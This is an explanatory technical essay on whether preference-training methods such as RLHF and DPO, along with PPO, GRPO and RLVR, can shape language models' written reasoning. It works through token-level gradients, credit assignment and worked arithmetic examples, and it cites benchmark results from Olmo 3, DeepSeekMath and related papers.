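# The limits of RLHF and DPO, and whether they can shape structured reasoning in language models

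## Language models, preference training and the question of reasoning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of adjusting a language model after its main training, using judgements about which of two texts is better. Companies adopted them to turn models that only continue text into assistants that people like to use. The models of 2025 and 2026 also solve problems by writing out many steps before they answer, and people disagree about whether preference judgements can shape those steps. One argument that they cannot is that both methods act on a model only through the probabilities it gives to single words and word pieces.

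### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, compares the output of a model that has had only its initial training with that of a model that has also had later stages. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

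Researchers who train such a model by reinforcement learning call it a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the text so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

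A response can therefore become more likely only if at least one of its tokens becomes more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps that a model writes before its answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to prompts that asked for intermediate steps, often with an instruction such as "think step-by-step". Many newer models write a trace without being asked, because they have been trained to. One is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 Think, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes along with all its data and intermediate versions. A model writes a trace the same way it writes any other text, one token at a time, and each token joins the text on which all later tokens depend. When Ettinger and colleagues test the model, they follow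 the common practice of removing the trace and scoring only what comes after it. A benchmark score obtained this way is evidence about the model's answers and only indirectly about its reasoning.

### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it meant predicting the next token across about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code and documents. In a shorter stage that followed, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and thinking traces. So the "base" model, the version that exists before assistant training, had already been trained on many examples of worked reasoning.

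In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but it trains on prompts paired with good responses. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million prompts, and many of the reasoning traces came from other models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Later stages may change the structure of the model's traces, but they start from the structure it copied during SFT.

After SFT come the methods that use a judgement on the model's output.

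In classic RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use these preference pairs to train a reward model that can score any response. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The H stands for "human", but Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems.

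DPO uses the same kind of pairs but trains the policy on them directly, with a loss that compares the two responses' probabilities. It needs no separate reward model, and in its standard form the policy does not generate new responses during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no preference data. A program checks the final answer against a known solution, or runs the code against tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of a reward that is either 0 or 1, minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. The penalty is optional, and the RLVR stage for the Olmo 3 Think models omitted it, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

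According to Lambert, DPO was the dominant method among open models in 2024, and developers turned to RLVR in 2025 and to training agents over many exchanges in 2026. Developers use RLVR for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies to each response. Developers still use RLHF with a learned reward model for tone, helpfulness and safety, and DPO as a stage between SFT and RLVR that takes little compute. This account relies mostly on open models, because the companies with the strongest models have not published their full training methods.

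It is tempting to conclude that preference training has nothing to do with reasoning anyway. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, writes that preference tuning is largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs that failed, assigns form to SFT, taste to preference tuning and judgement to RLVR. The Olmo 3 results do not divide so cleanly. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage:

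| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

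On four of the five reasoning benchmarks, the DPO stage added more than the first RLVR run did. But that run lasted only 750 steps, and when the team continued it to 2,300 steps, AIME 2025 rose to 78.1 and ZebraLogic to 80.1, so the comparison between the two methods isn't a fair one. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model also lost two points on the MATH benchmark after DPO. Still, gains of four to six points are well outside the noise, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about half a point for tests like these. They also found that RLVR worked better after DPO than directly after SFT. Training on pairs of whole responses changed something that matters for solving problems, though we can't tell from the scores what it was.

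### "Token-level" in two senses

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from one adjective. Lambert's textbook calls SFT a per-token update and describes RLHF as working on the response level. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put pretraining, SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLVR into a single formula that runs token by token:

$$\text{change in weights} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

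This is the contribution of one response of $T$ tokens, and training averages it over many responses. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction to move the model's weights to make token $t$ more likely. The number $c_t$, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient coefficient, sets whether training raises or lowers the token's probability, and how strongly. In pretraining and SFT, it equals 1 for every token.

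Lambert's account is consistent with that of Wang and colleagues. In both RLHF and DPO, the judgement applies to a whole response, but training adjusts the probability of each token. Wang and colleagues show that when the reward arrives only at the last token (an outcome reward) and later rewards are not discounted, the return at every position equals the reward for the entire response. A filler word such as "so" therefore has the same return as a number the solution depends on. Some algorithms subtract a learned estimate of how well the response was going, which makes the coefficient on each token's update differ, but the only outside information is still a single judgement of the whole response.

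Reinforcement-learning approaches to language models also differ in the unit they count as an action. *DéjàQ* treats each token as an action, while Lambert's textbook treats the whole completion as one. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes blocks of several tokens, which it argues are closer to units of reasoning. Changing the unit redefines the action but does not add any evaluation of individual reasoning steps.

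### Four meanings of "structured reasoning"

If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 16 pupils, how many are left? The school has 84 pencils and gives away 80, so 4 are left.

(a) One kind of structure is the organisation of the written trace. A model might first write a plan (find the total, find the number given out, subtract), then carry it out, then check that 80 and 4 make 84. Or it might start by multiplying 7 by 16, notice that the product doesn't help solve the problem, and go back. A reader can see and count instances of planning, checking and backtracking without knowing whether the arithmetic is right.

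(b) A check on the final answer does not test whether each step is valid or uses the results of earlier ones. Suppose the trace has the same tidy plan but reads 7 × 12 = 82, 16 × 5 = 78, 82 − 78 = 4. It passes because the answer is correct, although the first two steps are false. A trace that reads 7 × 12 = 82 and later 84 − 80 = 4 also passes. Its last line is true but does not use the total it worked out earlier.

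(c) The structure can be an explicit object, such as a program, a formal proof or a plan. For example, the model writes the expression `7*12 - 16*5` instead of prose, and an interpreter evaluates it. The structure then has rules that something outside the model enforces. Anand and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a model keeps a table and edits it as it reasons. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes furthest. Its training leaves the language model's weights unchanged and instead learns an explicit program, with a check on the type of output at every step.

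(d) The computation inside the network consists of the many vector operations the model carries out between reading the problem and writing "4". The model may form something equivalent to 84 and 80 and subtract, or it may have nearly settled on 4 before writing the first line of the trace, so that the written steps add little to the result. The written steps could be the same in either case.

A language model can meet one of these four definitions of structured reasoning without meeting another, in practice as well as in principle. A trace can be well organised but contain invalid steps, a network can produce a valid program without working anything like that program internally, and a network can compute the right intermediate values without writing any of them down. A claim that some method "cannot produce structured reasoning" can't be judged true or false until its author specifies which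 definition is meant.

### The argument against preference training

The case that RLHF and DPO cannot do the job has five premises.

1. The methods touch only token probabilities.
2. The label belongs to a whole response, so no step earns credit or blame.
3. The label is a ranking, which does not say how much better the preferred response is.
4. Training selects among things the model could already do.
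5. The written steps are not the computation that produces the answer.

Therefore these methods cannot control structured reasoning.

Each premise has reasonable support. The formula from Wang and colleagues supports the first, since it has a term for every token but none for a plan, a lemma or an inference. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* supports the second by criticising RLVR for using a signal that shows whether an attempt failed but not where it went wrong. In the pencil problem, a grader that checks only the answer counts the trace with 82 and 78 as a success, and training makes both errors more likely. The third premise is clear from how people collect the data, since a labeller who marks one solution as better leaves the same record whether the other had a clumsy phrase or a broken proof.

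The fourth premise is close to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute changed little besides the post-training. The result shows how much post-training can improve the performance of a fixed base model, but it does not rule out that the training also created new abilities. Lambert now expects the theory to hold only for light post-training, not for the large reinforcement-learning runs behind the leading models. On the fifth premise, Anand and colleagues doubt that traces faithfully reflect the underlying computation; some may be plausible justifications after the fact.

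The premises do not all aim at the same target, though. The fifth concerns the computation inside the network and leaves the organisation of the trace alone. The second bears hardest on the validity of steps. Somebody could accept all five and still expect preference training to make a model plan and check more often. The second premise also proves more than its defenders may want, because RLVR gives one verdict per response too. If that were enough to rule out any influence on reasoning, it would rule out the influence of the very method that developers now use to build reasoning models. (The third premise does not carry over: a verifiable reward is an absolute verdict, not a ranking.)

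The conclusion that training cannot shape the steps also doesn't follow from the premise that no label singles out a step. It requires the further assumption that training shapes only what a label singles out, which defenders of preference training deny.

### The rival view

The rival view holds that if a model reasons in tokens, training that changes its tokens also changes its reasoning. Once the model has written "84" and "80", those numbers are part of the input for everything that follows, so it can use them in the subtraction. Making the model more likely to write the correct total therefore gives later steps better input. Similarly, the text after "let me check" tends to be a check, so training the model to write that phrase more often should lead it to check more often. The first premise, which the argument treated as an obstacle, then describes how preference training affects reasoning.

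Training can also reward a useful step without labels on individual steps. In an invented example, a model ends half of its attempts at problems like the pencil one with a check, and gets 80% of those right, against 60% of the attempts without a check. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7. Reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with this average pushes attempts with a check up by 0.1 on average and attempts without one down by 0.1. Preference pairs also favour checking. If each pair contains one attempt of each kind, and the labeller prefers the correct answer whenever only one is correct, the attempt with the check wins 32% of the pairs and loses 12%. The rest are ties on correctness. Among the pairs that correctness decides, checking wins about 73% of the time, even if no labeller notices the check. Because the information is spread thinly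 over many verdicts on whole responses, learning this way is inefficient but possible.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from RLVR. Wang and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-R1 on outcome rewards elicited elaborate chains of thought from a base model without supervised reasoning data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such behaviours as arising spontaneously in training, without being programmed. Both sources describe traces, which are far better evidence of how reasoning is organised than of the computation inside the network. "Without supervised reasoning data" also refers only to the later stages of training, and a base model such as Olmo 3's has already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 scores after DPO are more direct evidence about preference training, but they record only answers.

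The rival view also relies on assumptions. In the example, training made checks more common because the model already wrote one half of the time. If it had never written one, training would have had nothing to reinforce, and the fourth premise would apply again. The labeller in the example also preferred correct answers. Real labellers, human or machine, may prefer long or confident ones, and Lambert's textbook lists length bias among the known problems with RLHF. The averaging that made checks more common would then do the same for padding. Preference training will therefore change how the model reasons on the page, but in whatever direction the preferences favour, so the claim that it shapes reasoning is weaker than the claim that it controls it.

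The claim that preference training can shape reasoning depends most on the assumption that the written tokens help produce the answer. If the network uses "84" and "80" when it produces "4", then changing what it writes changes how it reaches the answer. But if it had already computed 4 before writing either number, training could make the written steps neater without changing the reasoning.

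## What RLHF and DPO compute, token by token

The first premise, that RLHF and DPO act only on token probabilities, can be tested by working through their equations. The premise is true, but it rules out less than it seems to, because the whole network produces each token's probability, and under the right conditions a judgement on a whole response can translate into credit or blame for individual tokens.

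### The RLHF objective

RLHF needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

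Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% probability. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the differences, so that amount can't be determined from the labellers' choices.

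The policy then trains on an objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become about 150 times more likely than it was under the reference model costs half a unit of reward. Developers want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and because without it the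 policy may end up writing the same few high-scoring responses.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty can be split into one term per token. The reward model gives the complete response a single score, so the score has no per-token terms.

### How PPO and GRPO spread one score over many tokens

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that classic RLHF uses to maximise this objective. It treats the score as a reward that arrives with the last token, $T$:

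$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$. To turn these rewards into an update, PPO builds on the policy gradient, a standard result which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, give token by token. Without discounting of later rewards it reads

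$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Every $G_t$ includes the final score, so the coefficients differ only because of the KL penalties, as Wang and colleagues found for outcome rewards.

PPO then replaces $G_t$ with an advantage, which varies from token to token. It trains a second network, the value function, to estimate from the text so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage measures how much better things went at a token than the value function predicted. At one extreme setting, it compares the final result with the estimate just before the token. At the other, it compares the estimate just after the token with the one just before. PPO normally uses a blend of the two.

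Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by splitting it into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6. After "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 =", the value function estimates a 0.7 chance of a correct answer. The model then writes "48", the estimate drops to 0.05, and the model gives a total of 108, which scores 0. If we ignore the KL penalties, the advantage of "48" is −0.65 or −0.70, depending on the setting, while the advantage of "108" is −0.05 under both. PPO therefore assigns nearly all the negative advantage to the wrong product without using labels for individual steps.

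The result is only as accurate as the value function, which has to predict a low score once 48 appears. It learns only from scores given at the ends of responses, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a model trained for mathematics, notes that this makes it hard to train the function to be accurate at every token. The value function is also usually about as large as the policy, so PPO takes a lot of memory and computation.

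PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move any token. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and for each token with advantage $A_t$ it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

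Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value function. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four responses is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, every token in the correct response gets +1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. GRPO multiplies these numbers by $\rho_t$, with the same clipping as PPO, and divides each response's total by its length.

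*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model and groups of 64 responses. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper also tested a version in which a different kind of reward model scores each step, and each token gets the sum of the normalised step scores that come after it. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the one with a single score per response. GRPO only assigned the step scores to tokens, so the information about steps came from the reward model.

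Later users have mostly applied GRPO to RLVR instead. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both do this and leave out the KL penalty, so only the clipping restrains the policy. Zhang and colleagues show that when developers keep the penalty, GRPO's KL term lacks a weight it needs if the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, so the update doesn't exactly follow the stated objective.

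### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best policy has a known formula, which makes it possible to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

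$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. It does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$: the reference model with every response made more or less likely according to its reward.

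Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO fits it to the labels as RLHF fits its reward model. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

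$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

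The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if there are enough preference labels and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't show that the two methods approach that optimum in the same way, or that training on a fixed set of pairs reaches it. The 2023 experiments tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on film-review sentiment, summarization and dialogue, none of which requires a long chain of steps. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's summaries did so about 57% of the time.

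As with any log-probability, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The loss depends only on the two totals, so it stays the same if one token's term rises by 0.1 and another's in the same response falls by 0.1. Every token's log-probability within a response therefore has the same coefficient.

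### Two solutions to 17 × 6

A preference pair for the problem 17 × 6 might have "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102" as the preferred solution and "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, total 108" as the rejected one. For simplicity, we count each number as one token.

The solutions are identical up to and including the second equals sign. Each token up to that point follows the same text in both solutions, so it has the same probability and adds the same term to both sums. The loss subtracts one sum from the other, so these terms cancel exactly throughout training. The pair therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of "10 × 6 = 60".

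The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the factor in the gradient is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficients for the first update are these:

| Token | Text before it | Coefficient on its log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| all of "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 =" | the same in both solutions | +0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| "42" | … 7 × 6 = | +0.05 |
| "total" | … 7 × 6 = 42, | +0.05 |
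| "102" | … 42, total | +0.05 |
| "48" | … 7 × 6 = | −0.05 |
| "total" | … 7 × 6 = 48, | −0.05 |
| "108" | … 48, total | −0.05 |

The rejected solution goes wrong at "48", but "108" follows correctly from it, since 60 + 48 = 108. DPO still pushes "108" down with the same coefficient as "48", which trains the model slightly against correct addition. The coefficients shrink later in training, to about 0.012 each once the preferred solution leads by 2 in implicit reward, but they remain the same for every token after the branch.

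Tokens with equal coefficients can still change by different amounts, depending on their probabilities. The network's last step turns a raw score for each token in the vocabulary into a probability, and the push on a token's own raw score is the coefficient times one minus the token's probability. Suppose the model gives "48" a probability of 0.1 and, after the wrong product, gives "108" a probability of 0.98. The push on the raw score is then −0.045 for "48" and −0.001 for "108". The addition step is therefore fairly well protected at first, but the protection weakens as the probability of "108" falls. The loss can also fall without "42" or "102" becoming more likely. It falls whenever the gap between the two totals widens, even if both solutions become less likely.

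GRPO gives almost the same first update here. If the policy had sampled these two solutions as a group of two, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and the shared tokens would cancel again because the solutions are equally long. The coefficients would have the same pattern on a different scale. PPO with a good value function would differ, because it would give "108" a coefficient near zero.

The uniform coefficients are a design choice. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), for example, multiplies the terms for each sentence by GPT-4's score for that sentence.

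### How far a push on a token reaches

All these methods fit the token-by-token formula of Wang and colleagues, so the first premise is literally correct. But the gradient of one token's log-probability has a component for nearly every weight in the network. The last layer computes the probability of "42" from the previous layer's vectors, and so on back to the layer that reads the prompt. To find the update, the training software works backward through these layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the probability.

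If part of the network computes 7 × 6 and passes the result forward as a vector, training that makes "42" more likely can strengthen that part. It can also strengthen something cruder, such as an association between "7 × 6 =" and "42" that involves no multiplication. Training affects the intermediate vectors only through the tokens they help produce, because the vectors have no probabilities of their own to raise or lower.

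The model also uses the same weights in every context, so raising or lowering the probability of "42" in this solution changes how it continues other texts, including ones that mention neither 17 nor 6. For the same reason, the probability of "10 × 6 = 60" may drift during training even though its coefficient is zero. The equations don't show how far these effects spread, and only experiments can measure that.

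One limit of RLHF and DPO is that their loss depends on the network only through its token probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities to every token in the training data therefore have the same loss, even if one works out multiplication problems and the other has memorised the answers. Which kind of network training produces depends on the starting weights and on which changes gradient descent can make most easily.

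A written plan is a string of tokens, so the first premise doesn't prevent RLHF or DPO from shaping how a trace is organised. The premise matters more when the goal is to shape the computation inside the network, because very different computations can produce the same probabilities.

### From rewards for responses to credit for tokens

The first DPO update assigns equal blame to every token in a response, but the policy DPO aims for assigns it unevenly. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by some of the inventors of DPO, examines this difference. It describes writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is $s$ with that token added. Each action may earn a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process ends when the model writes its end-of-text marker.

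For a process like this, the optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, gives the total reward to expect from writing token $a$ now and continuing in the best possible way. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the corresponding figure before the choice of token. With the KL penalty included, the three quantities satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s')$$

with $V^* = 0$ at the end of the text, and the best policy is

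$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a formula of this same form, so the scores can be read as Q-values.

Rafailov and colleagues then prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one. The proof works backwards from the end of a text. At the last token, the reward determines the Q-value, which determines the value of the state before it, and so on back to the prompt. This works because a text only gets longer, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Conversely, given the Q-function, one can solve the first equation for the reward. One consequence is that every language model, even one that writes nonsense, is optimal for some token-level reward.

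Putting the two equations together gives the result that matters for credit:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The left side is the token's implicit reward. The right side is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes in value, meaning the prospects for the rest of the response. When the only reward comes at the end, every earlier token's implicit reward is just the change in value. Summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the value of the prompt. Both responses share that value, so it drops out of the comparison, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss. The 2024 paper therefore leaves the updates unchanged and adds an interpretation of the token terms that applies once training has succeeded.

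In the 17 × 6 problem, suppose the reference model writes "42" with probability 0.8 and then always reaches 102, and writes "48" with probability 0.2 and then always reaches 108. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the two solutions weights of $0.8e$ and $0.2$, so the best policy writes "42" with probability 0.916 and "48" with probability 0.084. After "48", it still always writes "108". The implicit reward is therefore about −0.87 for "48" and exactly 0 for "108". The optimal policy penalizes only the wrong product, although the first update had the same coefficient for both tokens.

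Whether training gets from one to the other depends on the pairs. The single pair above constrains only the difference between two totals, so training can satisfy it equally well by making "48" unlikely or by making "108" very unlikely after "48".

To separate them, the data must also contain pairs that branch later. For example, two solutions might both contain "48" but end in "total 108" and "total 118", which are both wrong. If labellers who look only at the answer split evenly between them, training on such pairs keeps "108" and "118" in the same proportion as in the reference model. With enough of these pairs, all the possible continuations of "48" stay in proportion. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so they can't all fall together, and training can only penalize the wrong solution by lowering the probability of "48" itself. In the same way, pairs that branch after "42" isolate the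 addition in the correct solution.

Suppose some solutions contain "7 × 6 = 48, total 102", where a second mistake happens to correct the first. Labellers who look only at the answer will prefer this to "48, total 108". DPO will then learn to favour "102" after "48", which is correct according to the labels. So the pairs can identify credit for whatever the labellers reward. If they reward answers, this may differ from credit for valid steps.

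Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to differences that leave the best policy unchanged and that no comparison of complete responses to one prompt could reveal. The theorem holds when both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end. It doesn't guarantee that the pairs in a given dataset branch in useful places. Two solutions that a model writes independently may diverge within the first few words, and then nearly every token comes after the branch and gets the same coefficient. This is one reason some researchers build pairs that differ from a chosen step onwards.

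Rafailov and colleagues also looked for credit assignment in a trained model. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, trained with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and been offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. When they computed each token's implicit reward, the false salary and job title stood out with low values, while the other tokens, including those between the two errors, kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. In other examples, "busted knee" stood out in the same way in a summary of a post about running, and "iPhone" in one about cameras.

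This is weak evidence that a model can learn to judge particular words from labels on whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues present it as qualitative and ask for a larger study. The researchers planted the errors by hand, and each error directly contradicts the post, so the model had to compare a summary with its source, not follow a chain of steps. The result could also arise if DPO simply made the model more confident in general, because tokens that were already unlikely, such as a false salary, would then lose the most probability. The coloured summaries alone can't rule this out. None of the examples has a token like "108", which is wrong only because an earlier token was wrong.

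A second experiment in the same paper gives less direct but quantitative evidence. If a DPO model's token probabilities track future reward, searching for the most probable complete summary should give better results than picking tokens one at a time. Rafailov and colleagues kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step, and the share of comparisons the model won, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15% on 256 test posts. When they kept more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The probabilities evidently held some useful information about how good the finished summary would be, but also errors that a wider search exploited.

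### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, start from the same picture of states and tokens but reach a much less hopeful conclusion. They identify two assumptions in how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models: the state consists only of the actions taken so far, and training spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. They argue that together these assumptions reduce a sequence of decisions to a single one, in which the policy picks a whole response and then receives its reward, as in a multi-armed bandit problem.

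They then simplify GRPO. They drop the KL penalty, assume that no token has reached the clipping limit, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the correct answers to a question then share one positive advantage $A^+$, and all the wrong ones share a negative advantage $A^-$. At the first update on a fresh batch, the gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{A^+}{|y_i|} \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{A^-}{|y_i|} \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

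where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$. The part for correct answers is supervised fine-tuning on text that the model wrote itself. The part for wrong answers is the same thing in reverse. Samineni and colleagues call the procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In their own version, correct and wrong answers have equal fixed weights.

To test whether the two methods also perform alike, they trained several models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These are percentages of problems solved:

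| Model and test | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning, correct and wrong answers | Filtered fine-tuning, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
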